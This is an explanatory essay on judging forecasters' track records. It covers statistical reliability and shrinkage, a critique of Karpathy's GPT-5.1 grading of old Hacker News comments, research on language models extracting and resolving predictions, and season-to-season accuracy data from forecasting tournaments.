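Reliability also predicts how much of a lead people will keep. Revelle and Condon give the example of trainee pilots who average 50 on a test with a reliability of 0.5. A pilot who scores 70 has an estimated true score of 60, so 60 is the best guess for the next flight. For a pilot who scores 30, the best guess is 40. An instructor who praises the first and shouts at the second will probably see the first get worse and the second improve, and may conclude that shouting works. The change is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to get less extreme ones next time.

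The pilot who scored 70 was probably both good and lucky, and only the luck disappears. Revelle and Condon put the year-to-year reliability of baseball batting averages at about 0.38, so a player who bats .343 when the average is .260 should expect to bat about .291 the next year, much lower but still well above average.

The scores of last year's top ten forecasters would probably fall even if they were as careful as before, so a fall doesn't show that success made them careless. The more of their lead they keep, the stronger the evidence of skill. If the lead was all luck, they will on average keep none of it.

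Researchers can't calculate reliability from a single score per person, because they can't tell which part of it was luck. They often divide each person's questions at random into two halves, score the halves separately and correlate the results across people. If luck in one half is independent of luck in the other, the correlation estimates the reliability of a record half as long as the original. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite an analysis of tournament data in which this correlation was 0.75, with an average of about 21.5 questions in each half.

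The Spearman-Brown formula converts this figure to records of other lengths. Averaging over more questions leaves differences in skill unchanged, but the variance due to luck falls in proportion to the number of questions. If r is the reliability of the original record and the new one is k times as long,

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For 5 questions, k is 5/21.5, or about 0.23, and the reliability comes out at 0.41. For 50 questions, k is about 2.33 and the reliability is 0.87. The right-hand column shows what would happen if the correlation between the halves had been 0.36 instead:

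| Questions | Reliability if halves correlate at 0.75 | Reliability if halves correlate at 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The lower figure has some basis in data, since Atanasov and Himmelstein list correlations of 0.36 and 0.54 from the two seasons of a later tournament. Forecasters there didn't necessarily answer 21.5 questions per half, so the column is only a rough illustration.

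Forum comments are probably less reliable than the left-hand column suggests. In the tournament, people who updated their forecasts regularly had an advantage in both halves, which raised the correlation between them. Forum users rarely update, and the grader's guesses about what they meant add error.

The formula also requires the extra questions to be as informative as the original ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) says that better research and judgment should consistently improve performance on a good question. It gives as counterexamples the roll of a fair die and whether Apple's share price will be above a certain level on a certain date. Fifty predictions about share prices could therefore reveal less about a user's ability than ten about whether companies will release products on time.

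### Shrinking short records

Readers still need some way to compare users with short and long records. In *Correcting for Bias*, Brennan and Lee (2022) give a formula that the psychologist Truman Kelley published in 1947, which moves each score toward the group average:

estimated skill = (1 − reliability) × group average + reliability × observed score

Suppose that Eli has made five good calls, with a relative score of +0.10, and Fay has made 100 forecasts, with a relative score of +0.05. The average user of their forum scores −0.02, slightly worse than the crowd forecast. Using the reliabilities in the table, the estimates are:

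| | Observed score | Estimate, higher reliability | Estimate, lower reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli, 5 forecasts | +0.10 | +0.029 | −0.006 |
| Fay, 100 forecasts | +0.05 | +0.045 | +0.030 |

Eli's observed score is twice as good as Fay's, but Fay has the better estimate in both columns. With the lower reliability, the best guess is that Eli is slightly worse than the crowd, despite five good forecasts. He may still be an exceptional forecaster, but five forecasts are too few to show it.

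Shrinkage makes predictions more accurate in other fields too. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975), Efron and Morris used 18 baseball players' batting averages from their first 45 times at bat in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Pulling the early averages toward each other gave better predictions overall than using each player's own average unchanged.

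Shrinkage also stops people with very few forecasts from filling both the top and bottom of a leaderboard. But it requires choosing which group's average to pull scores toward. If Eli is a labour economist and all five of his calls were about unemployment, pulling his score toward the average of a forum full of programmers may be too harsh. The average of other economists would be a better starting point, if the site has enough of them to estimate it.

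### Twenty predictions about one boom

All of these calculations assume that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. Suppose that Gus writes twenty comments during a technology boom, predicting that various start-ups will survive, that certain shares will rise and that programmers' salaries will keep growing. Nearly all of these predictions will come true if the boom continues and fail if it ends, so as evidence of skill they are closer to one prediction than to twenty.

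There is a standard formula for this. If the luck in any two of n predictions has a correlation of ρ, then the average is about as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent predictions. With a correlation of 0.5, Gus's twenty predictions are worth about 1.9 independent ones. Even a thousand more comments about the boom would not take him past 2. With a correlation of 0.1, the twenty are worth about 6.9.

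Comparing Gus with the crowd doesn't solve the problem, because if he is more optimistic than the crowd about all twenty, his relative score still depends mostly on whether the boom continues. Splitting the predictions randomly into halves wouldn't reveal the problem either. Both halves depend on the boom, so optimists would do well in both and pessimists badly in both, and the calculated reliability would be excellent. Revelle and Condon describe the same fault in psychological tests, where repeating one item many times produces an extraordinarily high but meaningless reliability.

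A better check is to divide the predictions by period or subject, so that the same event is less likely to decide both halves. A grader could compare Gus's calls during the boom with his calls after it ended, or with his calls about elections. The grader could also average all the boom predictions into one score before combining it with the rest of his record. Both methods leave far fewer than twenty data points, which more fairly reflects how much anyone knows about his ability.

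### Why a weak correlation can hide a strong one

So far, noise has mostly made people look more skilled than they are. It also makes real relationships look weaker than they are, which is called attenuation. If the errors in two measures are independent of each other and of the true scores,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Luck affects any test of whether skill lasts, because it lowers the correlation between one year's scores and the next. Suppose that forecasters' skill never changes, that they answer five questions a year, and that their yearly scores have a reliability of 0.41. Their skill correlates perfectly from one year to the next, but their scores will correlate at only about 0.41. Someone who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that most of the skill disappears within a year.

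Attenuation is a bigger problem for studies of whether upvotes go to accurate comments, because a single outcome is a very noisy measure of how good a forecast was. If the true correlation between votes and accuracy is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.8 for vote totals and 0.1 for accuracy scores, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.14. Even if votes tracked accuracy perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.28. With 50 comments, the standard error of a correlation near zero is also about 0.14, so a study of that size could easily miss the relationship.

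*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* found that human ratings of forecasters' written explanations correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, but 0.40 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. Some of this increase probably comes from luck averaging out over many questions. But the season figure also compares forecasters rather than single forecasts. A forecaster's season score can reflect habits such as updating often, and people with those habits may write better explanations in general, even if the ratings are little help in predicting which of their forecasts will be right.

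Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found a correlation of 0.52 between brothers' mental traits, which rose to 0.81 after he corrected for unreliable measurement. The correction is risky when reliability is low, because a small error in estimating it can change the answer a lot. If the observed correlation is 0.14 and the reliability of votes is 0.8, a reliability of 0.2 for accuracy implies a true correlation of 0.35. A reliability of 0.05 implies 0.7, and 0.02 implies 1.1, which is impossible.

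The errors may not be independent either. If a grader can see the vote totals and grades popular comments more leniently, the observed correlation could be higher than the true one. Votes and accuracy may be strongly related even if the observed correlation is weak, but to show this, a researcher needs a separate estimate of the reliability and a grader who can't see the votes.

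## Grading old comments by named users

To score an ordinary forum user, someone must first collect the user's comments, find the predictions in them, work out what each one claimed and how confidently, estimate how likely the event seemed at the time, and check whether it happened. Andrej Karpathy's Hacker News project of December 2025 went almost straight from collecting comments to assigning grades. Most of the faults readers found in it come from the missing steps.

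### Karpathy's 930 threads

Karpathy downloaded the 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015, along with all their comments, and sent them one at a time to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58. The model could browse the web, according to *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025), the website that displays the results.

For each thread, Karpathy asked the model to summarise the discussion, research what had happened since, and pick the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments. He also asked it to note anything else of interest, grade individual people from A+ to F "considering what happened", and rate how interesting the thread was from 0 to 10. His program then ranked users by their average grade.

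These grades can't show whether anyone was well calibrated, because Karpathy never asked for a probability. Suppose one user wrote in 2015 that a start-up had a 60% chance of surviving, and another wrote that it couldn't fail. If it survived, both could get an A, although the second was far more confident.

The prompt also had no deadlines, no list of claims to check and no instruction to skip people who had predicted nothing. The model wrote its account of the outcome before it graded anyone. It gave each person one letter grade for the whole thread, even if they had made both good and bad predictions.

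### What readers found in the grades

In the Hacker News discussion of the project, users compared the grades with the original comments. In 2015, one commenter had written that they would love to see Apple's programming language Swift on more platforms, and that it "could become a serious Javascript competitor". The model gave this a C− as a failed forecast, but the reader who found it thought it was a wish.

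Other graded comments were descriptions rather than predictions. One user got an A for remarking that in the game *Dwarf Fortress*, learning to avoid whatever crashes the game is just another task. Another A went to a comment describing how the American general Curtis LeMay had stripped the gun turrets from his bombers about seventy years earlier.

The model also misread some comments. One user had complained in 2015 that Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, felt like an echo chamber where everyone put up a facade. The model gave this a B−, partly because the comment "implicitly underestimates" how long the site's approach could last. The user objected that they had made no claim about that. Someone else replied that many readers of a start-up forum would take "I don't like it" to mean "it won't work". That may be true, but then the grade applies to a prediction readers might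 have inferred, and the writer had no chance to say how likely they thought it was.

In a thread about encrypting websites, one user got an F for doubting that every site needed it. The comment ended with an update thanking people for their replies and admitting that they had raised points the writer hadn't considered. Another user got an F for mentioning two free suppliers of security certificates, StartSSL and WoSign, which the industry later stopped trusting. The public ranking that Karpathy published alongside the threads (*Hall of Fame*) includes someone who recommended the same two suppliers and got an A, "docked slightly" for doing so. That person had written much more, so a better grade may have been fair, but the same advice counted far more heavily against the user who got an F.

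Several readers thought the model rewarded mainstream opinions. The top-ranked user got an A+ for stressing the security benefits of running a web browser as separate processes, in a comment that mostly announced a feature the browser already had. Another user, ranked 250th, attributed their good grades to "status quo bias" because they had said that visual programming languages would not catch on. Unlike the browser comment, this was a prediction, and it came true, but without a baseline forecast nobody can tell how much credit it deserves.

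Karpathy agreed with some of this. He wrote that the model was "a little too willing to give out grades" for comments that were good or bad in a general sense but didn't predict much. He also noticed that it could identify many users from their usernames, and he thought this slightly biased its grades. The second problem is more serious for testing whether respected users are more accurate, because it could inflate their grades, just as letting the grader see vote totals could.

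One of the project's defenders pointed to a commenter who predicted in 2015 that the headset maker Oculus would end up more successful than the smartwatch maker Pebble, which shut down about a year later. The model chose this as the most prescient comment in its thread, and it was a real forecast that came true. But nobody in the discussion measured how often the grades were right. The complaints don't give an error rate either, because people who look themselves up are probably quicker to report an unfair F than an undeserved A.

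### A top place on three grades

The public ranking shows how many grades each position rests on:

| Place | Displayed score | Number of grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.73 | 41 |
| 3 | 3.65 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.64 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.64 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.63 | 3 |

Seven of the top ten users had seven grades or fewer. The sixth-ranked user had two A+ grades and an A, and both A+ grades were for comments posted on the same day about the messaging app Telegram. Some grades in the longer records aren't for predictions. In its notes, the model described one comment by the second-ranked user as "more summary than prediction", and it gave the fourteenth-ranked user a C for submitting an article, with "no visible prediction".

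Karpathy describes the scores as "imdb-style", and the displayed figures fit a simple form of shrinkage. If an A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4, an A− as 3.7 and so on, each score is the average of the user's own grades and three extra grades of about 3.07, roughly a B. The extra grades explain why the site displays 1.46 for a user with three Fs and a D, whose own average is 0.25. One reader took that score for a bug.

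Three extra grades are probably too few. The tournament data in the previous section would justify adding about seven average results to each record, or nearly forty with the less favourable figures. Letter grades for loose comments are presumably noisier than scores for explicit probabilities, so they probably need even more.

All the grades come from a single month, so they can't show whether accuracy persists. Somebody could grade December 2016 and December 2017 in the same way, for perhaps another $58 each, and see whether the same people ranked highest. But if the model's grades are biased towards the same usernames every time, the rankings will be similar each year even if nobody has skill. A fair test of persistence needs a better grading method as well as more months.

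### Collecting comments and finding the predictions

Collecting comments is the easy part on Hacker News, where anyone can read old threads. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes giving an AI model a user's last 1,000 comments with the instruction "Profile this user". A track record is better if it covers all of a user's comments, not only those from front-page threads, because a person may write differently in quieter discussions.

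Deleted comments are harder to deal with, because people who remove their failed predictions will seem more accurate than they were, and only a copy saved before the deletion can fix this. Dates can also be wrong. When Hacker News moderators give an old submission a second chance on the front page, the site resets the times on its comments. One user pointed out that a comment written before an event could then appear to come after it, so a forecast would look like a remark about the news.

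Researchers were working on how to separate predictions from other text long before modern language models. UzZaman, Blanco and Matthews (2012), in *TwitterPaul*, searched about 16 million tweets from around the 2010 football World Cup for predictions about the matches. They wrote grammatical patterns, such as a team's name followed by "will win", and sorted the tweets they found into categories, including strong predictions ("I predict Portugal will win for sure") and weak ones ("Spain wins", or a bare score). They separated these from expressions of support ("I want Brazil to win"), questions, retweets and reports of others' predictions, including those of the octopus the system was named after.

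They then checked a sample by hand. Of the tweets the system labeled strong predictions, 88.6% were correctly labeled, and it found 78.6% of all the strong predictions in the sample. It found 95.2% of the weak predictions, but only 40.8% of the tweets it labeled weak predictions were correctly labeled. The system will therefore attribute many predictions to people who never made them. This matters less when averaging a large crowd, since some of the mistakes cancel out, but a few false predictions can change one person's score.

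Most users in the study had short records. About 94,000 made a single prediction, around 1,000 made five, and only 31 made fifty. UzZaman and colleagues tried giving more weight to users with better records, but this hardly improved their forecasts of the matches. They thought the users' lack of history might be one reason.

Language models can now do this sorting without hand-written patterns. *Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to decide whether tweets about cryptocurrencies contained predictions. The instructions excluded most sarcasm, and questions such as "Will Bitcoin rise?" unless the writer clearly implied an answer. If a tweet had several predictions, the model kept only the main one. That is reasonable for studying a market's mood, but an individual's track record should include every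 prediction, because otherwise the grader could end up choosing which ones count.

The model's labels agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.75. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most comments aren't predictions. Suppose two graders each mark 20% of comments as predictions and agree on 90% of all comments. They would agree on 68% by chance, so their kappa is only 0.69. A grader who marked nothing as a prediction would label 80% of the comments correctly but find no predictions.

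Even perfect extraction finds only the predictions that people chose to publish. Users who comment only when they are sure will seem better at forecasting than they are, as in tournaments where people pick their own questions. Comparing users with a baseline corrects for easy predictions, but not for the predictions that a cautious user considered and didn't post.

### Threads and lists made for predictions

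Some people avoid the extraction problem by starting with comments that are obviously predictions. Around the start of 2026, a Hacker News user introduced Hacker News Oracles, which takes the top comments from the site's yearly "What are your predictions?" threads and scores them with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. These threads are a good source because people post in them to make predictions, and the year sets a natural deadline.

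A user in the Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the alternative reading site frontpage, reported that the model gave points for predictions it couldn't confirm. A 2025 comment contained seven of these, and it earned points for making so many specific and non-trivial predictions. The creator agreed that scoring 2025 made little sense and removed that year. The project also used only the top comments, so it can't show whether popular predictions do better than unpopular ones.

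Grading by hand allows more careful judgments but covers fewer predictions. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor quotes named people's forecasts about AI and gives each a short verdict. Of the twelve that had come due, Taylor judged one correct, one partially correct, and ten false or mostly false. The correct one came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year.

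Taylor warns against concluding from the list that people who expect a lot from AI are poor forecasters, because people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to be the ones who expect dramatic progress. The list is also what Taylor calls a convenience sample, so it doesn't show how any of these people did overall. And nearly all twelve predictions depend on how fast AI improved in one year, so they resemble Gus's twenty comments about a technology boom.

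### Fixing the claim, the deadline and the probability

Suppose a user named Hana wrote about a small smartwatch company in December 2015, "Lovely product, but hardware is brutal. They'll probably be gone in a couple of years." A grader might take "a couple of years" to mean the end of 2017, but "gone" is harder to interpret. Suppose a bigger company bought the firm in 2016 and kept selling the watches. Hana was right if "gone" includes takeovers, but wrong if it means that the watches disappear.

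If "probably" means 70% and the baseline was 30% under either definition, Hana's relative score is +0.40 under the first definition and −0.40 under the second. A grader who already knows about the takeover can determine her score by choosing the definition, perhaps without noticing.

Even professionals leave terms undefined when millions of dollars are at risk, so forum users will too. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a market on the exchange Kalshi about which AI model would be "top-ranked" on a certain date. The rules didn't specify whose ranking counted. On Polymarket, another exchange, traders put over $200 million into whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt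 and trousers, and traders argued over whether this was a suit. The final ruling was that it wasn't.

Predictions without a deadline are often impossible to score fairly. One old comment from the Karpathy discussion predicted no more "AI winters", meaning collapses in funding and interest. Another user pointed out that a claim about the whole future has no workable terms. An AI winter would prove it wrong, but it could never be proved right. A grader can leave such claims out or apply one rule to everybody, such as checking all undated predictions after five years. Five years is arbitrary, but choosing it in advance prevents the grader from picking an end date that suits a favourite.

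Some predictions also fail only because they come true shortly after their deadline. One person in Taylor's list predicted that an openly available model as good as OpenAI's o3 would exist by the third quarter of 2025. One came out in the fourth quarter, and Taylor graded the prediction "False, but close". A yes-or-no record should still count this as No, since the writer chose the date, but the grader can keep the note about timing beside it.

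The last thing to settle is what the words meant as a probability. People in Taylor's list write "more likely than not", "near guaranteed" and "zero chance". One helpfully wrote "likely (p=.6)", but another person's "likely" could easily mean 80%. It is safer to give each phrase a range and score both ends of it. The ranges below are only illustrations:

| Phrase | Range | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
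|---|---|---|---|
| "I wouldn't be surprised if" | 15–50% | 0.72 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| "more likely than not" | 51–65% | 0.24 to 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.42 |
| "probably" | 55–85% | 0.20 to 0.02 | 0.30 to 0.72 |
| "near guaranteed" | 90–99% | 0.01 to 0.00 | 0.81 to 0.98 |

If takeovers count, Hana's relative score is between +0.29 and +0.47, so she beat the baseline whatever she meant by "probably". If a person's range runs from negative to positive, the comment doesn't show whether they beat the baseline.

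With a longer record, the grader can compare Hana's words without translating them into numbers. Suppose 80% of the things she called probable happened, but only 75% of the things she called certain did. Readers then learn no more from her "certainly" than from her "probably", whatever number she had in mind for either.

### Estimating how likely it seemed at the time

The best baseline is one recorded at the time, such as a market price, a bookmaker's odds or a published survey. Most forum predictions have no such baseline. A Hacker News user suggested comparing the points of the comments on each side of an argument. This would show which side the forum liked, but the score would then depend partly on votes, which is a problem because people may later want to compare it with votes. Often the only choice is a base rate, such as the share of young hardware companies that closed or changed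 hands within two years.

The grader could instead tell a language model to ignore everything after December 2015 and estimate the chance that Hana's watchmaker would be gone by 2017. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can do this. They gave nine models, including the GPT-5.1 that Karpathy used, several hundred questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, and some afterwards.

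The models still did much better on the older questions, though they would have scored about the same on both groups if they had managed to ignore what they knew. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models have read so much about famous elections and wars.

The newer questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions about events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions therefore seems to have come from having the outcomes in its training data.

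A grader who checks the models' explanations for signs of the problem will usually find none. Among the models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the explanations didn't refer to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had larger gaps than the others.

In Hana's case, suppose that the chance really looked like 30% in 2015, but the model's estimate is 60% because it is influenced by knowledge of the takeover. Her relative score then falls from +0.40 to +0.07, which gives her too little credit for a bold prediction that came true. Knowledge of the outcome also makes the scores of people whose reasonable predictions failed too low, because the event they missed looks more predictable than it was.

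People have this weakness too. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published a paper in 1975 on how knowing an outcome affects judgments of probability. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether AI models can spot biased writing in the news, defines hindsight bias as presenting a known outcome as if it had been obvious beforehand. Its warning signs include "anyone could have seen this coming" and mentioning early warnings without the uncertainty of the time. It accepts writing that describes how opinion was divided and then says which side proved right. A grader's note should also describe that division. The notes in Karpathy's ranking rarely do, and many say that a comment "nailed" something.

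Letting the model search old web pages helps only if the results contain nothing from after the right date. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimated that 1.65% of results from its date-limited searches revealed something from after the cutoff. If leaks occurred independently, a grader who read 50 results would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one. The leaks seemed to have little effect on that system's overall scores, but its model was forecasting events that weren't in its training data, whereas any current model has been trained on plenty of text about the years after 2015.

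Even without leaks, a model's unaided guess may be little better than a base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four Claude models questions from Polymarket without letting them search. On events after their training, the models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only 0.024 to 0.033 better than giving every question the same probability. That probability came from the outcomes of the same questions, which nobody could have known beforehand, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the models. Newer models with good search tools may do better. But for old comments, a base rate with a source has the advantage that the person being graded can check it.

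### Deciding what happened

Language models are better at determining what happened than at ignoring what they already know about it, but their accuracy varies a lot by subject. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three language models the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions and compared their answers with the exchange's. The best method, a vote weighted by each model's confidence, was right 83.4% of the time, while answering No to everything would have been right 59% of the time. Accuracy was over 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on questions about companies, a favourite subject on Hacker News.

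Having several models vote raised accuracy by only one percentage point, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Letting them debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, and Kota thinks this was because models dropped correct answers in response to others that were confident but mistaken. But when all three independently gave the same answer with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests accepting those answers automatically and sending the rest to people.

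Stronger models that can do their own research make fewer mistakes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for the answers to 1,499 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements. An experienced forecaster carefully checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and the other two were Yes or No answers to questions that should have been annulled because the required data didn't exist. On their own, the Gemini models wouldn't have annulled any questions.

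That reluctance would cause more errors with forum comments, where "can't tell" is often the right verdict. Hana's comment had no written rules for deciding whether it was right, unlike the questions in these studies, so error rates for comments like hers are probably higher.

Wen and colleagues looked at harder cases, 259 Polymarket questions whose outcomes traders had formally disputed. Five models agreed with the final ruling in 71% to 90% of them. Holders of a digital token decided the rulings by vote, and they may have been wrong, so agreeing with a ruling doesn't prove a model was right. The researchers also asked models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A grader can't expect to spot every future dispute by reading the claim, though careful wording is still worthwhile.

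Good forecasters look overconfident when the grader records outcomes incorrectly. Suppose the things Hana calls 90% likely happen exactly 90% of the time. If the grader gets 5% of outcomes wrong at random, her calibration table will show that only 86% of them happened. If the grader gets 17% wrong, it will show about 76%.

### A better procedure

Most of these problems come from letting one grader see everything at once. Splitting the work prevents a grader from adjusting the claim to suit the outcome, or the outcome to suit the person:

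| Stage | What the grader sees | What the grader records |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The comment, the one it answers and the date, without username, votes or outcome | The exact quotation, claim, deadline and probability range, or "no prediction" |
| Baseline | The claim and the date | A price, odds or base rate from that time, with its source |
| Resolution | The claim and the deadline | Yes, No or can't tell, with a source |
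| Checking | A random sample from every stage | A second set of answers, made without seeing the first |

Hiding the username may not be enough. One participant in the Hacker News exchange argued that language models can recognise well-known users from their style alone. Another suggested having a model rewrite the comments first, and a third asked how anyone could grade a comment after changing it. A fourth proposed extracting the concrete predictions and marking those as true, false or indeterminate. This removes the commenter's style, because the grader sees only a statement such as "This company will stop operating independently by the end of 2017".

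Hindsight can still bias the extraction stage, because a model that reads a 2015 comment has been trained on later text that reveals the outcome, and a human grader may remember it. Fixed rules for deadlines and phrases limit this bias, but the only way to remove it completely is to extract predictions before their outcomes are known. Somebody could extract the predictions from this month's comments now, publish the claims and deadlines, and resolve each claim when it falls due, though the results would take years.

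The second grader should be a person for at least part of the sample, since two models may misread a comment in the same way. The sample should include comments that the first grader marked "no prediction", so that the second grader can catch predictions the first one missed. The site should publish the kappa for each stage separately, because good agreement about outcomes means little if the graders disagree about which comments were predictions.

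Grading also takes people's time, on top of the $58. In the study with the Gemini models, people took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question carefully, even with AI help. At that rate, 100 claims would take about 22 hours, or about eleven and a half if people handled only the 53% of cases where Kota's models disagreed or were unsure. That is manageable for a study of a few dozen users, but hardly for everyone on a large forum.

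### Fairness to the people graded

The people in Karpathy's ranking wrote casual comments under their usernames and found out ten years later that a machine had publicly graded those comments. One of them said they had deliberately avoided making predictions on the site. Karpathy invited readers to scroll to the bottom of the list for "the noise of HN". A user could be ranked there on four grades, some of them for comments that were wishes or descriptions rather than predictions, and that user's employer may know the username.

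Several participants objected to the project itself. Karpathy presented it partly as a reminder that future models will be able to examine everything people do today, and concluded that it was "Best to be good". One critic replied that being good offers little protection, because it often means being out of step with the powerful. Willison calls the prompt for profiling users "mildly dystopian". These objections would apply even if every grade were correct. They are weaker for a columnist paid to make predictions than for someone who once complained about a website.

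A site that publishes such records anyway should let people correct them. Each entry should link to the original comment and show the claim, deadline, probability range and source, so that the writer can object to a particular step. Kota describes a similar system for settling markets, where a proposed result becomes final unless someone disputes it within a set period, from two hours to two days. Traders dispute only about 1.5% of results. Forum users would need much longer to respond, and the site would need to notify them that the record exists.

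Corrections can inflate the scores of users who check their records, because people will dispute an undeserved F but not an undeserved A. To balance this, the site should recheck a random sample of undisputed grades. Letting people withdraw also biases the remaining scores upwards, because those with poor scores have the most reason to leave, so the site should at least publish how many have left.

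It could also keep a record private until it contains a reasonable number of resolved predictions, and leave out the list of worst users. Seeing a stranger's four bad grades from one December does little to help a reader decide whom to trust.

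## Forecasting tournaments: does accuracy last from season to season

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of the grading problems in Karpathy's project. The organisers fix each question and its deadline in advance, and the forecasters give their own probabilities, so nobody has to guess what they meant. Many forecasters return the next year, so researchers can check whether those who did well before do well again.

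### The Good Judgment Project

Most of the evidence comes from a single competition. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, had university teams compete to forecast world events. A typical question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year.

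According to *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), the project recruited people through email lists, professional societies, research institutes, alumni associations and word of mouth. Recruits needed at least a bachelor's degree, and they spent about two hours on tests of reasoning and political knowledge and another hour on training. More than 80% were men, and the average age was 36. In the first season, anyone who made at least 25 forecasts got a $150 gift certificate. The amount later rose to $250.

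The tournament ran for four seasons of about nine months each, with 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions. The typical question stayed open for nearly three months, and people could update their forecasts as often as they liked. Forecasters worked alone, worked in teams, or traded in a play-money market. Outside the market, the project ranked people by their average daily Brier score, on the 0 to 2 scale. If someone skipped a question or started late, the project filled the gap with the average score of the others in their group.

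After each season the project invited the top 2% of each group to become superforecasters. Most then worked in elite teams of about a dozen. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the best individual in the second season, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

### How well one season predicts the next

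The best-known figures come from *Superforecasting*, a book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. Kokotajlo cites it for a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and for the claim that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year.

Other researchers have found both lower and higher correlations in the same project. Atanasov and colleagues compared people's ranks in neighbouring seasons, leaving out the superforecasters, and got 0.37 and 0.44. The correlation of 0.75 between random halves of people's questions, which an earlier section used to estimate reliability, also comes from this project. The table adds two figures from a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition:

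| Comparison | People | Correlation | Better of two people does better again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, one year to the next | All forecasters | 0.65 | 73% |
| Ranks, Season 2 to Season 3 | 412, no superforecasters | 0.37 | 62% |
| Ranks, Season 3 to Season 4 | 244, no superforecasters | 0.44 | 65% |
| Random halves of each person's questions | 515, working alone | 0.75 | 77% |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, first season | 326 volunteers | 0.36 | 62% |
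| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, second season | 547 paid participants | 0.54 | 68% |

The last column converts each correlation into something closer to the forum reader's problem. Suppose the reader picks two forecasters at random and looks up which of them scored better the first time. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the same person scores better the second time is

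1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If accuracy did not persist, this would be 50%. Luck is very unlikely to explain any of the figures in the table. With 412 people, for example, a true correlation of zero would rarely produce a measured correlation above 0.1. But even the highest figure means that the better of two forecasters comes second almost a quarter of the time.

The two rank correlations come from the working paper that became *Crowd prediction systems*. Atanasov and Himmelstein credit it correctly in their review's table, but in the text they mistakenly credit a 2020 paper about how forecasters update their beliefs.

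### Why the figures differ so much

The 0.75 is the highest partly because both halves of the questions come from the same period. Someone who had plenty of free time then and read the news every day would do well on both. Atanasov and Himmelstein found signs of this effect. The correlation between halves was 0.83 when they scored only each person's last forecast on a question, compared with 0.68 for first forecasts. They suggest that the last forecast partly reflects how much effort people put into updating, which varies little from question to question. For judging forum users, who usually comment only once, 0.68 is probably the better guide.

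Forecasters' circumstances can change between the years being compared. Kokotajlo points out that volunteers have children, fall ill or start new jobs, and then stop following the news for a while. He therefore thinks the tournament understates how predictable accuracy would be among full-time staff.

The scoring rules probably lowered the rank correlations further. Suppose Ana answers nearly every question in one season and comes near the top, then answers only a fifth of them the next. The project gives her an average score on the questions she skipped, so she drops towards the middle of the table even if her judgment is as good as ever. Using ranks instead of scores has a smaller effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 between scores becomes about 0.63 between ranks.

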